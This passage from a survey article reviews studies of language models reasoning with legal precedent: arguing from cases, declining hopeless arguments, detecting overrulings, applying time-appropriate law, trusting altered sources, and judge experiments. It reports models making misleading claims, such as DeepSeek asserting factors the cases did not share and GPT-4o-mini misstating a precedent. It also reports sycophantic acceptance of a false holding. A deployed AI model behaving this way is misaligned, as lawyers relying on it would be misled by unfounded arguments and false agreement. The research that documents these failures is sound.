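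These percentages probably exaggerate how often models missed something important. The score counts every factor in all three cases, though a good advocate leaves some of them out. It also gives a decisive fact, such as a bribe, the same weight as a minor detail. Models without built-in reasoning may also have run short of space, because the researchers capped them at 500 tokens for an argument with about 36 factors to cover, though the researchers considered that limit sufficient.

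*Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion* (Zhang and Ashley, 2025) reports a second experiment, which used cases of four to six factors and a cap of 1,000 tokens. Working alone with a standard prompt, GPT-4o-mini mentioned 77% of the factors and Llama 4 Maverick 93%, up from 42% and 54% in the first experiment. The prompts also differed, so the cause of the improvement isn't certain, but Llama 4 Maverick's score on short cases shows that its lower score on long ones was not simply due to an inability to recognize factors.

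### Declining to argue

Sometimes neither precedent helps, and the model should say so. If it argues anyway, it produces what looks like a real argument, and a lawyer in a hurry may file it. Testing for this also helps show whether a model is comparing the cases or only filling in a template, which it could do even when neither precedent helps. A model that refused every request would get full marks on this part, so declining counts in a model's favor only if it can also argue when a precedent does help.

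Three of the eight models never declined, and Llama 3 70B declined once in 30 attempts. The DeepSeek model wrote in its reasoning that it should stop if the cases had no factor in common. It then falsely claimed that the new case and the precedent both involved security measures and a defendant who knew the information was confidential. One of GPT-4o's few lapses was milder. It listed facts from the new case that did favour the plaintiff, but without comparing them to anything.

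The researchers' standard for a hopeless case is legally questionable. In the example they print, the new plaintiff had guarded its information and the defendant had used invasive techniques to get it. The plaintiff in the first precedent had disclosed its information in negotiations and in a public forum, and still won. The two cases share no factor, so by that standard the model should decline. But a lawyer would gladly cite that precedent. If a plaintiff with two facts against it and none in its favour won, a plaintiff with two facts in its favour and none against it should win more easily. Lawyers call this an argument a fortiori, "from the stronger". The prompt told the models to stop when there was no common factor, so the test fairly measures whether they followed that instruction, but it is a less reliable measure of whether they knew when a precedent was useless.

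The results also depend heavily on the set-up. In Zhang and Ashley's experiment, GPT-4o working alone declined none of 90 such sets, compared with 87% in the earlier study. It still declined none when given a longer prompt that stressed when to abstain. GPT-4o alone also declined none of the "mismatched" sets, in which the precedents had been decided against the side meant to use them.

A separate check helped. Zhang and Ashley had one copy of the model write the argument and another, the "factor analyst", compare it with the case lists and order a stop if the argument had no basis. A third copy then polished the prose. With this check, the four models declined between 73% and 92% of the mismatched sets. The rates varied much more on the sets with no shared factor: 13% for GPT-4o, 27% for GPT-4o-mini, 42% for Llama 4 Scout and 88% for Llama 4 Maverick. On arguable cases, the arguments still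 mentioned at least 88% of the factors, so the checker can't have stopped many of them.

In one example, GPT-4o-mini, working alone, argued for the defendant that the new case and the precedent both involved disclosures to outsiders and in a public forum, though only the precedent did. The checker compared the lists, found nothing in common and stopped the argument. So the model could make the comparison when that was its only task, but skipped it when asked to argue.

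### Past cases left as prose

Coding the factors in every precedent in advance takes a lot of work, and the list of factors may be missing one that a later case needs. Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, tried leaving past cases as short descriptions instead. Their cases were made-up credit card applications. Five possible factors favoured approval, such as a stable job, and five favoured rejection, such as a history of missed payments.

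The answer key came from a formal procedure that starts with a default result, such as rejection. A past case is relevant only if the new applicant has every factor in it. A relevant past case with the opposite result overturns the default, unless a more detailed relevant case with the default result overrides it. Suppose the bank once rejected someone with a limited credit history, and approved someone with a limited history, a low income and a long, stable job. A new applicant has a limited history and a good relationship with the bank. The approval is irrelevant because this applicant lacks two of its factors, so the default stands and the bank rejects the application.

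The researchers compared three methods. In the first two, a model read all the past cases in a single prompt, either with or without instructions for the procedure. In the third, a hybrid, the model judged whether each past case was relevant and extracted its factors, and an ordinary program applied the procedure. These are GPT-4o's scores, with 50 new applicants behind each percentage:

| Method | Default | 6 factors | 8 factors | 10 factors |
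|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no procedure | Reject | 54% | 46% | 18% |
| One prompt, no procedure | Approve | 60% | 62% | 80% |
| One prompt with procedure | Reject | 64% | 52% | 28% |
| One prompt with procedure | Approve | 54% | 48% | 44% |
| Hybrid | Reject | 24% | 74% | 98% |
| Hybrid | Approve | 46% | 66% | 96% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite showed a similar pattern. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that language models can handle this kind of reasoning when there are few factors, but need help from a symbolic program when there are many. The scores do not support the claim about few factors well. When the new applicant has six of the ten factors, a random past case has about one chance in sixteen of being relevant, and about half of the relevant cases will go against the default. With ten past cases, the default should therefore be correct roughly 73% of the time. A program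 that always gave the default without reading the cases would have beaten GPT-4o at six factors, whichever method GPT-4o used.

The second half also has a simpler explanation. When an applicant has all ten factors, every past case is relevant, so the model can't make the hybrid's main mistake of treating irrelevant cases as relevant. The answer key also becomes lopsided, because at least one past case will nearly always overturn the default, whichever default it is. Without the procedure, GPT-4o scored 18% and 80%, about what it would score by rejecting four in five of these applicants regardless of the default. The researchers noticed that models sometimes just counted the facts for and against, even when instructed not to.

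The result on extraction is more useful for reading cases. When the researchers wrote the descriptions, they kept only those from which a model could recover exactly the intended factors. When they later used the same prompt with the new applicant's factors as the list, accuracy on relevant cases was only about 80%, even though each description was just a few plain sentences about one person. A program that reasons perfectly from the extracted factors will still go wrong if the model has misread one of them.

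### Exercises and a real argument

In April and May 2024, Lee Peoples tested five systems on tasks closer to legal work. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, he used seven problems from a legal writing exercise book. Two tested analogical reasoning, one at a beginner's level and one at a skilled level, and the other five tested rules and statutes. He scored the answers in eight categories, including whether a system applied the rule, reached the right conclusion and made things up. Claude 3 Sonnet had the highest total and Lexis+ AI, a product built for lawyers, had the lowest. Lexis+ AI made something up in 57% of the tests, while Claude, GPT-3.5, Copilot and Gemini each did so at most once. The totals are weak evidence about analogy because only two problems tested it, and all five systems are now outdated.

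In a newer test, described in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Ho and Martin (2026) asked a model questions from the oral argument in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*. TikTok was challenging a law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, and relied on *Lamont*, a 1965 Supreme Court decision that protects Americans' right to receive speech from abroad. The government's lawyer, Daniel Tenny, had to explain why *Lamont* did not decide the case. The model's first answer contained arguments that Tenny reached only after Judge Sri Srinivasan pressed him.

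That is a strong answer to the kind of question this skill involves, and the model gave it without a list of factors. But it is only one answer, and Ho and Martin judged it themselves. Tenny had to answer on the spot, while the model may have learned his eventual answer in training, because the argument had been public since 2024.

The model also failed badly in the same trial. One question misstated the holding of *Holder*, a leading case on how far courts should defer to the government on national security. The model accepted the false holding and reasoned from it without checking what the court had decided. Ho and Martin call this sycophancy, or agreement with the user's framing. An advocate who did the same in court would be distinguishing, or relying on, a holding the court never made.

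## Choosing between precedents by court rank, date and validity

A lawyer who cites a decision needs to know what the court held and whether the decision is still binding. Much of the second question depends on rules about which courts must follow which and when a later decision displaces an earlier one. A program can apply these rules without judging who ought to win.

### Which decisions bind a court

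In England and Wales the Supreme Court is the highest court, followed by the Court of Appeal, the High Court and the county courts. Each court's decisions bind the courts below it, so county court decisions bind no other court. The Court of Appeal must also follow its own earlier decisions, as must the High Court in the simplified account given in *When Precedents Clash*. The Supreme Court normally follows its own decisions but may depart from them, and it usually sits with a larger panel to do so.

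A binding precedent can lose its force if a court with the power to do so overrules it, or if it was decided per incuriam, meaning in ignorance of an authority that the court had to follow. The Court of Appeal can disregard its own per incuriam decisions, but a lower court cannot disregard those of a higher court.

If the surviving precedents still conflict, the most recent decision of the highest court governs. Date matters only between courts of equal rank, so a High Court ruling from last month does not displace a Court of Appeal ruling from 1990. Courts prefer later decisions because political, economic or social change may have altered their approach. Courts in the United States use the same principle.

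### Two precedents that clash

Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo (2025), in *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models*, restate the theory in formal logic and give an example with three trade-secret cases:

| Fact | Favours | First precedent | Second precedent | New case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm guarded the secret | Firm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rival deceived the firm | Firm | No | Yes | Yes |
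| Product could be reverse-engineered | Rival | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Firm told outsiders | Rival | Yes | No | Yes |
| Winner | | Firm | Rival | Open |

Both precedents apply a fortiori but favor opposite sides, so the facts alone cannot decide between them. The new case differs from the first precedent only in the deception, which helps the firm, so a firm that won there should certainly win here. It differs from the second only in the disclosure to outsiders, which helps the rival, so by the same reasoning the rival should win.

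Suppose the first decision dates from 2010 and the second from 2018. The answer then depends on the courts:

| 2010 decision (firm won) | 2018 decision (rival won) | Court hearing the new case | Who should win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court of Appeal | High Court | High Court | Firm |
| Court of Appeal | Supreme Court | High Court | Rival |
| Court of Appeal | Court of Appeal | High Court | Rival |
| Court of Appeal | Court of Appeal | Court of Appeal | Firm |

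In the first row, the older decision wins because it comes from the higher court. In the second, the Supreme Court has overruled the Court of Appeal.

The last two rows have the same facts and the same precedents, but opposite results. The firm in the 2018 case had a stronger claim than the firm in the 2010 case, since its rival had deceived it and it had told no outsiders. The Court of Appeal should therefore have found for it in 2018, and by finding for the rival it went against its own binding precedent. The High Court has no power to correct that mistake and must follow the later decision. The Court of Appeal can set the mistake aside and return to the decision of 2010. (The formal theory infers a per incuriam decision from its result. A real court would also ask whether the earlier judges had overlooked the authority.)

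Checking a precedent's validity can mean following a long chain of decisions. A decision that appears to overrule a precedent may have ignored a higher authority. If so, Di Florio and colleagues restore the precedent, a step missing from the 2024 version of the theory. Their longer example starts with six relevant but conflicting decisions. Two drop out because they come from county courts, one because the Supreme Court later overruled it, and one because it went against a binding Supreme Court decision. The remaining two still conflict, and the Supreme Court's decision prevails over the lower court's.

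### Where the principle gives no answer

Suppose that two panels of the Court of Appeal decided the two precedents on the same morning. Neither panel could have read the other's judgment, so neither ignored a binding authority. The High Court is bound by both precedents but cannot follow both. They are equal in rank and date, so the principle leaves both results open. *When Precedents Clash* treats decisions from the same day, or even the same week, as simultaneous. It also proves that the principle always gives a single answer if at least one precedent binds the court and no two of the highest court's decisions are simultaneous.

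The principle requires at least one precedent to bind the court, and this condition matters more in practice than the rare tie. In the recipe dispute, each side can distinguish the precedent cited against it, so neither applies a fortiori. Under this strict test of relevance, the principle gives no answer.

### Finding the overruled case

None of the studies described here tested language models on puzzles like the one in the table. The closest is *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025), which tested whether models could recognise an overruling, using 236 pairs of United States Supreme Court cases. The pairs came from the Constitution Annotated, an official reference work that lists a case only if a majority of the Court expressly said it was overruling that case. The models received the full text of the later decision, including any dissents.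 Half of these texts were longer than 17,600 words, and the longest was about 116,000.

The researchers set three tasks. In the first, the model had to name every case that a decision overruled. In the second, it had to say whether the later case overruled the earlier one, and the right answer was always "true". In the third, it had to say whether the earlier case overruled the later one, which is impossible. In the last two tasks, the model could also answer "unknown". GPT-4o graded the names in the first task and agreed with human experts on 98% of a sample.

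| Model (2025 version) | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reversed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June preview) | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 (August) | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (May preview) | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning (July) | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (June preview) | 0.8% | 11.9% | 91.9% |

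There appears to be no published rerun on newer models. Some of the scores are also odd. Confirming an overruling ought to be easier than finding one, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse at confirming them because it was cautious, answering "unknown" 131 times. Its other answers were right 100 times out of 105, while GPT-5's were right 178 times out of 233, so a lawyer might prefer Gemini despite its lower score. Qwen's 2% is so low for a reasoning model that was given the text that a fault in the set-up seems as likely as a failure to understand.

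The first of Zhang and colleagues' three conclusions is that models do worse on older cases. GPT-5 named every overruled case in 82% of the decisions from 1954 onwards, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of those from 1810 to 1881. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores fell less, from 75% to 72% to 65% over the same periods. The earliest period has only 17 pairs, so Gemini's decline there comes to about two cases. The researchers suggest that archaic language, different citation styles and a shortage of old opinions in the training data could all contribute, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

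Their second conclusion, that models rely on shortcuts instead of legal understanding, rests on the contrast between the last two columns. A model can reject the reversed claim without reading the opinion, either by comparing two dates or by leaning towards "false". A perfect score there therefore proves very little about legal understanding, including whether it is absent. Dates are little help in the first task, because nearly every case an opinion cites is older than the opinion, yet the two best models still got more than 70% right. They may have remembered some of the answers, since the Court's overrulings are well documented. A better control would be to ask models whether the decision overruled a case that it only cited or distinguished. The right answer would be "false", and comparing dates would not reveal it.

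The researchers' third conclusion is that models can apply the rule that a case cannot overrule a later one when a question tests only that rule, but fail to apply it in a long, open-ended task. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rejected 92% of the reversed claims. But when asked to name the 1896 case that *Garland v. Washington* overruled in 1914, it gave *Miles v. Graham*, which dates from 1925 and does not appear in the opinion. The researchers print only this one error, from the weakest model on the open-ended task, and do not report how many there were. The example shows that the error can happen, but the model may simply have invented an answer without checking it.

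### Less drastic treatment

Overruling is the clearest treatment a precedent can receive, but later courts more often criticise, limit or distinguish it. Lawyers look up this history in a database called a citator. Free Law Project (2025), a non-profit publisher of court records, tested models for an open citator and found that only Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a recall above 90%, meaning it missed fewer than one in ten of the cases it should have flagged.

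Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, asked models to sort 239 real citations by how the later court had treated the earlier case. With five broad categories, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score, 79.1%, but always answering "limited or distinguished" would have scored 65%, because that answer was acceptable for 156 of the citations. The category closest to rival precedents was "conflict noted", for passages where a court observes that authorities disagree. Gemini found 12 of the 16 examples, but only about a third of the citations it put in that category belonged there. With 16 finer labels, GPT-5-mini had the highest score, 67.7%, compared with 55% for always answering "distinguished".

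*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reports a smaller test in which several models rejected good citations when the cited case appeared in a passage that distinguished or criticised another case. Each test set had at most 37 citations, so the result is only suggestive.

### Old events and new statutes

Researchers have run similar tests on newer models using legislation, where preferring the latest authority can be a mistake. A court that hears a dispute in 2023 about a guarantee given in 2016 will usually apply the law of 2016. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on Chinese judgments from the years after a new Civil Code took effect in 2021. Every model scored above 70% when the new code governed and below 25% when the old law did. The models were scored on whether they picked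 the same provisions as the court, so they could also lose marks for other reasons, but most errors came from applying the new code to old events.

All of the models scored above 80% on abstract questions about which law applies when. A hint about the timing of laws raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from below 15% to about 50%, but Claude Opus 4.6 stayed below 16%. This suggests that a model that always picks the newest decision will look competent on tests of precedent unless some items include an older decision from a higher court.

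In *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), extra reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 67% to 91% at judging whether a given version of a Chinese statute was in force on a given date. It did not help the model recall which version was in force, and the score on that task stayed near 60%.

A more reliable remedy is to have a program check dates instead of the model. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested this on questions about past German law. Their program found the date in each question and gave the model only the provisions in force at that time. Claude Opus 4.5 then answered 81% of questions about a single amended provision correctly, up from 35% when it answered from memory, and GPT-5.2 rose from 50% to 73%. A program could filter precedents by court rank and validity in the same way, if someone had recorded which decisions still stood.

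### When the supplied source is false

That remedy assumes that the supplied texts are genuine. Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, examined what happens when they are not. They measured models on four axes:

- Knowledge recall: answering from memory.
- Knowledge grounding: answering with genuine documents.
- Knowledge confidence: answering with documents that the researchers had altered to mislead.
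- Format perturbation: answering when the layout or wording of a multiple-choice question changes.

Their legal benchmark has 1,127 multiple-choice questions about pairs of European Union acts from 1953 to 2025. The acts in each pair are related in one of seven ways: one act repeals the other explicitly, repeals it implicitly, makes it obsolete, extends its validity, extends its application, completes it, or corrects it. A language model wrote the questions, and other models checked their quality. For comparison, the researchers also used questions from medical licensing exams. All the questions had four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

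| Model | Law: memory | Law: genuine texts | Law: altered texts | Medicine: memory | Medicine: genuine texts | Medicine: altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% | 64.1% | 67.1% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 67.3% | 68.1% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 62.6% | 63.7% | 11.9% |
| Mistral 3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% | 67.6% | 68.8% | 13.0% |
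| gpt-oss-20b | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% | 80.7% | 82.9% | 51.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 84.1% | 86.4% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 86.9% | 89.7% | 18.8% |

Genuine texts improved accuracy greatly in law but very little in medicine. Altered texts lowered most models' accuracy in law to below chance, so the models were relying on the false information. Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models rely on anything that looks authoritative, that larger models do so more, and that the problem is worse in law than in medicine.

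The last claim is weakly supported. With altered texts, four of the seven models did worse in medicine than in law, and the contrast comes mainly from the two gpt-oss models. The documents also differ in role, since the legal ones contain the rule that decides the question, while the medical ones are background passages that a model can check against the patient's symptoms.

It is also unclear what a model should do with a convincing forgery. One question is about which rules governed catches of saithe and herring on 30 December 1983. A new regulation had replaced the rules for saithe but left those for herring in place. The altered version extends the regulation to all fishing voyages, adds that it replaces all temporary arrangements, and moves the herring provisions elsewhere. Someone who read that version carefully would choose the answer marked wrong. The prompt included a warning that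 details might be misleading, but the models could not check the official text as a lawyer would.

Questions that a model could answer unaided provide stronger evidence that it trusts the supplied texts too much. gpt-oss-120b answered 62.6% of questions correctly from memory but only 13.4% with altered texts, so it must have given up a right answer on about half of all the questions, though some of those answers will have been lucky guesses. The larger models may have lost more accuracy partly because they read the texts more closely, since they also tended to gain more from genuine texts.

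The researchers used older exam questions to test whether format affects scores. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, changing the option labels, fixing the position of the right answer or asking for the wrong answers moved the average legal score by about six points at most. Gemini's legal average fell much further, from 87.3% to 51.8%, when "none of the provided options is correct" replaced the right answer. Gemini still scored 65.4% when given only the options, without the question. The researchers take this as a sign that models exploit patterns in the options, but the exam questions have been public for years, so the model may have memorized some of them.

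The study measures deference to a supplied source, despite the word "sycophants" in its title. No user states an opinion or pushes for an answer, so it does not show whether a model would accept a bad analogy to please someone. It also covers legislation and exam questions, not conflicts between decided cases.

### Two valid precedents of equal rank

A model with perfect scores on all these tests could tell a lawyer which authorities to discard. It might still be unable to choose between precedents A and B in the recipe dispute if the same court had decided both and no later court had disturbed either. A model that had learned to follow the latest decision would find for the rival if B were more recent, even though B does not compel that result.

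The principle of rank and date applies only after someone has established that both precedents govern the new facts. *When Precedents Clash* takes that judgment as given by assuming that a later court cannot distinguish a relevant case. Zhang and colleagues likewise left out decisions that later courts had merely distinguished or limited. Neither study tests how a model weighs the facts on each side, which is what makes the recipe dispute hard. To test this, researchers would have to keep the precedents equal in rank and validity, swap their dates to catch models that just pick the newest, and mark the reasons a model gives as well as the precedent it chooses.

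## Whether precedent decides the outcome

A judge or a language model can cite the right precedent in a well-argued opinion and still have decided the case for another reason. To find out whether the precedent decided the outcome, a researcher has to change it, keep everything else fixed and see whether the verdict changes, because reading the opinion more closely won't settle the question. Legal scholars did this with human judges before anyone did it with models.

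### A war crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) asked United States federal judges to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal. Each judge received one of four versions. The precedent either supported or went against the lower court's decision, and the defendant seemed either sympathetic or unsympathetic, a difference that had no legal bearing on the appeal.

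The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, although law professors had predicted that it would have a stronger effect than the defendant. The rates at which judges upheld the lower court differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but not the defendant's character, so someone who read only the opinions would have drawn the wrong conclusion about what influenced the decisions.

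In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving it the same packet the judges had received. Rapoport (2025) describes the packet as containing facts, briefs, and summaries of the lower court's opinion and the statute. The precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the defendant's character did not. Law students had shown the same pattern in an earlier run of the experiment.

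Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in other prompts told it to consider sympathy. It sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

The experiment can't show that GPT-4o applies precedent correctly, although *Judge Dread?*, in the Law Society of Ireland's magazine, describes the study as concluding that GPT-4o is a competent judge that does so. Spamann and Klöhn call their precedent weak, and a court may have good grounds to distinguish a weak precedent. GPT-4o's verdicts depended on the precedent, but a model that followed every precedent it was given would have produced the same result. Testing a strong precedent as well as a weak one would show whether the model can tell them apart.

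The human study may also have been too small to detect a moderate effect of precedent. Only 32 judges took part, or about eight for each version.

### An accident in Kansas or Nebraska

Posner and Saran's later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, uses a car accident instead of a war crime. The design comes from *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024), in which Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges a fictitious lawsuit and asked which state's law governed it. The answer depends on where the court sits. Wyoming has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies, while South Dakota has a looser standard under which the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute applies. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both parties lived.

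| Court | Accident in | Both parties live in | Law that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas |

Each row came in two versions, one with a sympathetic plaintiff and one with a sympathetic defendant. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, which quotes the paper, reports that GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in 100% of its decisions and the judges did so in 52% of theirs. *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, a longer French account, reports that GPT-5 made no errors under either the rule or the standard. Sympathy had no significant effect on the model or the judges.

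The table suggests that the judges' 52% may come from some of them favoring one state's law rather than from random guessing. A judge who always applied the same state's law, wherever the court and the accident were, would be right in exactly half of the versions. In a 2021 version of their paper, Klerman and Spamann report that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. A judge who disliked the cap would deliberately get half the cases wrong. Not all of the judges did this, because in two of the eight versions, both under Wyoming's rule, every judge followed the law.

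Klerman and Spamann acknowledge that the design also has a flaw. Wyoming's doctrine is not only firmer than South Dakota's but different in content, since Wyoming's points to the place of the accident and South Dakota's to the parties' home. If judges follow Wyoming's doctrine more often, they may be responding to its firmness, or they may think that the place of the accident should govern.

Other models' scores varied widely. Computertrends reports 100% for Gemini 3 Pro, 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 79% for o4-mini, 75% for Llama 4 Maverick, and 50% for both Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1. A model would also score 50% if it always applied the law of the place of the accident, regardless of which court was hearing the case.

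Strict rule-following seems to depend on the model and the task, and it became more reliable in the strongest models of 2025. Posner and Saran's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a blog post that Anthropic's Claude drafted and the two scholars edited, suggests that GPT-4o's strictness in the war crimes experiment is deeply embedded in its architecture. These scores count against that claim, because GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released later, followed the law only half the time on the accident case.

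GPT-5 may have seen the accident case in training, because Klerman and Spamann's paper had been public since 2021. Memory of the paper could have helped it with South Dakota's standard, where the "correct" answer rests on the researchers' own reading. But it would still have had to give different answers for different courts, so remembering a single verdict would not have been enough.

### Are departures from the rule mistakes?

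Legal scholars call a judge a formalist if the law and the facts alone settle that judge's decisions, and realists doubt that many judges work this way. The models were formalists in both experiments, but Posner and Saran don't conclude that GPT-5 is the better judge. In a lecture in April 2026, Posner pointed out that students also apply the law rigidly and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

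The argument is that experienced judges are generally better at judging than students, so GPT-4o, which decides like a student, probably lacks something that judges learn on the job, such as knowing when a rule would produce an injustice. On this view, the judges' departures are part of their skill. Under a standard like South Dakota's, some may not even be departures, because a standard leaves the judge room to decide.

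Even if judges are better overall, it doesn't follow that they are better in this respect. A medical student may wash his hands more carefully than a surgeon with thirty years' experience. Defending the judges' departures from the law would require showing that they tend to occur where following the law would be unjust. The full-compensation awards might pass this test, since a cap can leave an injured person short of money whether or not the person is likeable. The war crimes verdicts are much harder to defend, because the judges treated the two defendants differently based on characteristics that had nothing to do with the appeal.

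Kieffaber (2026) argues for consistency in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*. He imagines a new country in 2030 where elected legislators write the laws and a language model called Judge.AI serves as the courts. The model decides disputes, and people can find out in advance how it would rule. He says that textualists, who want judges to apply only the words of a statute, must welcome such a judge, and that any who refuse were never really textualists.

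His argument concerns statutes, but predictability is also the best defence of following precedent. With judges following the law about half the time, neither party to the accident case could have known which state's law would govern it. But Posner and Saran added a note to Claude's draft saying they doubt there are many cases where applying rules strictly is desirable.

Both sides tend to overlook that common-law judges can legitimately avoid an unjust result by distinguishing the precedent and openly stating the difference. In the war crimes experiment, the judges did not mention the characteristics that seem to have influenced them, so a later court could not have reviewed that part of their decision. Posner fairly objects that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict, but the experiment that inspired *Judge AI* found the same fault in judges.

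Posner also thinks that models learn an "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out what influences judges' decisions. That could help explain why GPT-5 is so strict, but it doesn't explain GPT-4.1's behavior, since GPT-4.1 presumably learned from much the same opinions.

### Six ways to supply the law

In both experiments the researchers gave the model a short, prepared packet. A court that used a model would have to choose what to put in the packet. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, tested whether that choice affects the verdict and the reasons. They took 13 recent judgments of the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of assembly, which Article 11 of the European Convention protects. The models read the Court's short summary of the facts, decided whether the country had violated Article 11, and gave their reasons.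 The researchers counted a verdict as correct if it matched the Court's.

The models worked under six conditions:

- Facts only.
- Outline: the facts and the Court's four-step test for Article 11.
- Passages: the facts and extracts from the Court's published guide to Article 11 that a search program found similar to them.
- Map: the facts and material from a chart of the doctrine, which links each legal test to the questions it raises and the cases that illustrate it.
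- Both: the passages and the map material, side by side.
- Plan: the same two sources after GPT-5 had merged them into a work plan, with the decisive questions marked and the relevant precedents listed under each.

| Model | Facts only | Outline | Passages | Map | Both | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64% | 77% | 100% | 87% | 100% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 77% | 100% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
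| GPT-5, low reasoning | 77% | 62% | 62% | 85% | 85% | 100% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 85% | 92% | 54% | 85% | 77% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69% | 85% | 100% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 38% | 39% | 46% | 69% | 69% | 85% |
| Average | 73% | 75% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 96% |

Engel and colleagues conclude that doctrine strongly guides the models. The averages rise steadily, but individual models moved in opposite directions. With similar passages, GPT-4o went from ten correct cases to all 13, while GPT-5 on high reasoning fell from eleven to seven. With only 13 cases, each is worth nearly eight percentage points, so a handful of close disputes could account for much of the pattern. Telling the models which steps to follow, without giving them any case law, made no clear difference.

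To reduce the risk that models had memorised the cases, the researchers chose judgments that the Court delivered after the training data of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o ended, in July and October 2023 respectively. The other models have later cut-offs and may have seen the judgments in training. Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect score from the facts alone could therefore be recall, although Gemini 3 Pro has the same cut-off of January 2025 and got only five cases right. Engel and colleagues argue that extra material could not improve a model's score if the model were recalling the judgment. That is true of perfect recall, but a model that had partly memorised a case might do better when given a related passage.

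Retrieval may also have given the models the answers. The guide dates from 2025, so it could discuss some of the 13 judgments, and the researchers describe no step for removing them when they built the search. GPT-5, which wrote the work plans, has a training cut-off of September 2024. The researchers told it not to predict the outcome, but if it had learned of a judgment in training, it could still have marked the right question as decisive. The improvement of the two older models therefore does not clearly show that they reasoned better from doctrine.

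Some of the tested models also graded the reasons, so some may have marked their own work. They used mostly legal criteria, such as depth of analysis and use of precedent. On the researchers' "answer score", which runs from 0 to 1, the average was 0.64 with the facts only, 0.68 with passages, 0.71 with the map and 0.78 with the plan. Part of this rise comes from the scoring method, because the graders rewarded citations to specific paragraphs, which a model with no documents can hardly supply. The largest gains were indeed in the use of precedent and the tracing of sources.

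The paper gives more prominence to a "composite score", which also counts the quality of the retrieved material and shows much larger gains. Under the stated formula, a condition without retrieval should keep its answer score. But in the published tables, every composite score in the two conditions without retrieval is three quarters of the answer score, as if the model had retrieved something worthless. This inflates the benefit of retrieval. Retrieving similar passages appears to add 0.146 to the composite score, but only about 0.04 to the answer score.

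The quality of a model's reasons often did not match the accuracy of its answers. Given only the facts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got every case right but scored 0.61 for its reasons, while GPT-5 on high reasoning scored 0.75 and got two cases wrong. When the models had similar passages to work from, the opinions with higher scores were, if anything, less likely to reach the Court's result.

Engel and colleagues varied how much law the models received, but the law always favored the same outcome, unlike in the war crimes appeal. They did not test whether a model would change its verdict if given a false guide in which, for example, the Court tolerated bans on peaceful marches. Molfetta and colleagues' results with altered statutes suggest that it often would.

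### Swapping the authority

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, changed which law the model had to apply without rewriting the law itself. They tested seven open models, with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, and required each to name the legal authority behind its verdict. In the main test, the model read the facts of a human rights case and decided whether the country had violated Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private and family life. It then read the same facts and decided whether the country had violated Article 3, which forbids torture and inhuman treatment. The researchers counted a response to the swap if the final verdict differed between the two.

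Suppose prison staff read a prisoner's medical letters without permission. A model that takes the article into account will probably find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3. A model that responds only to the unpleasant facts may find a violation of both.

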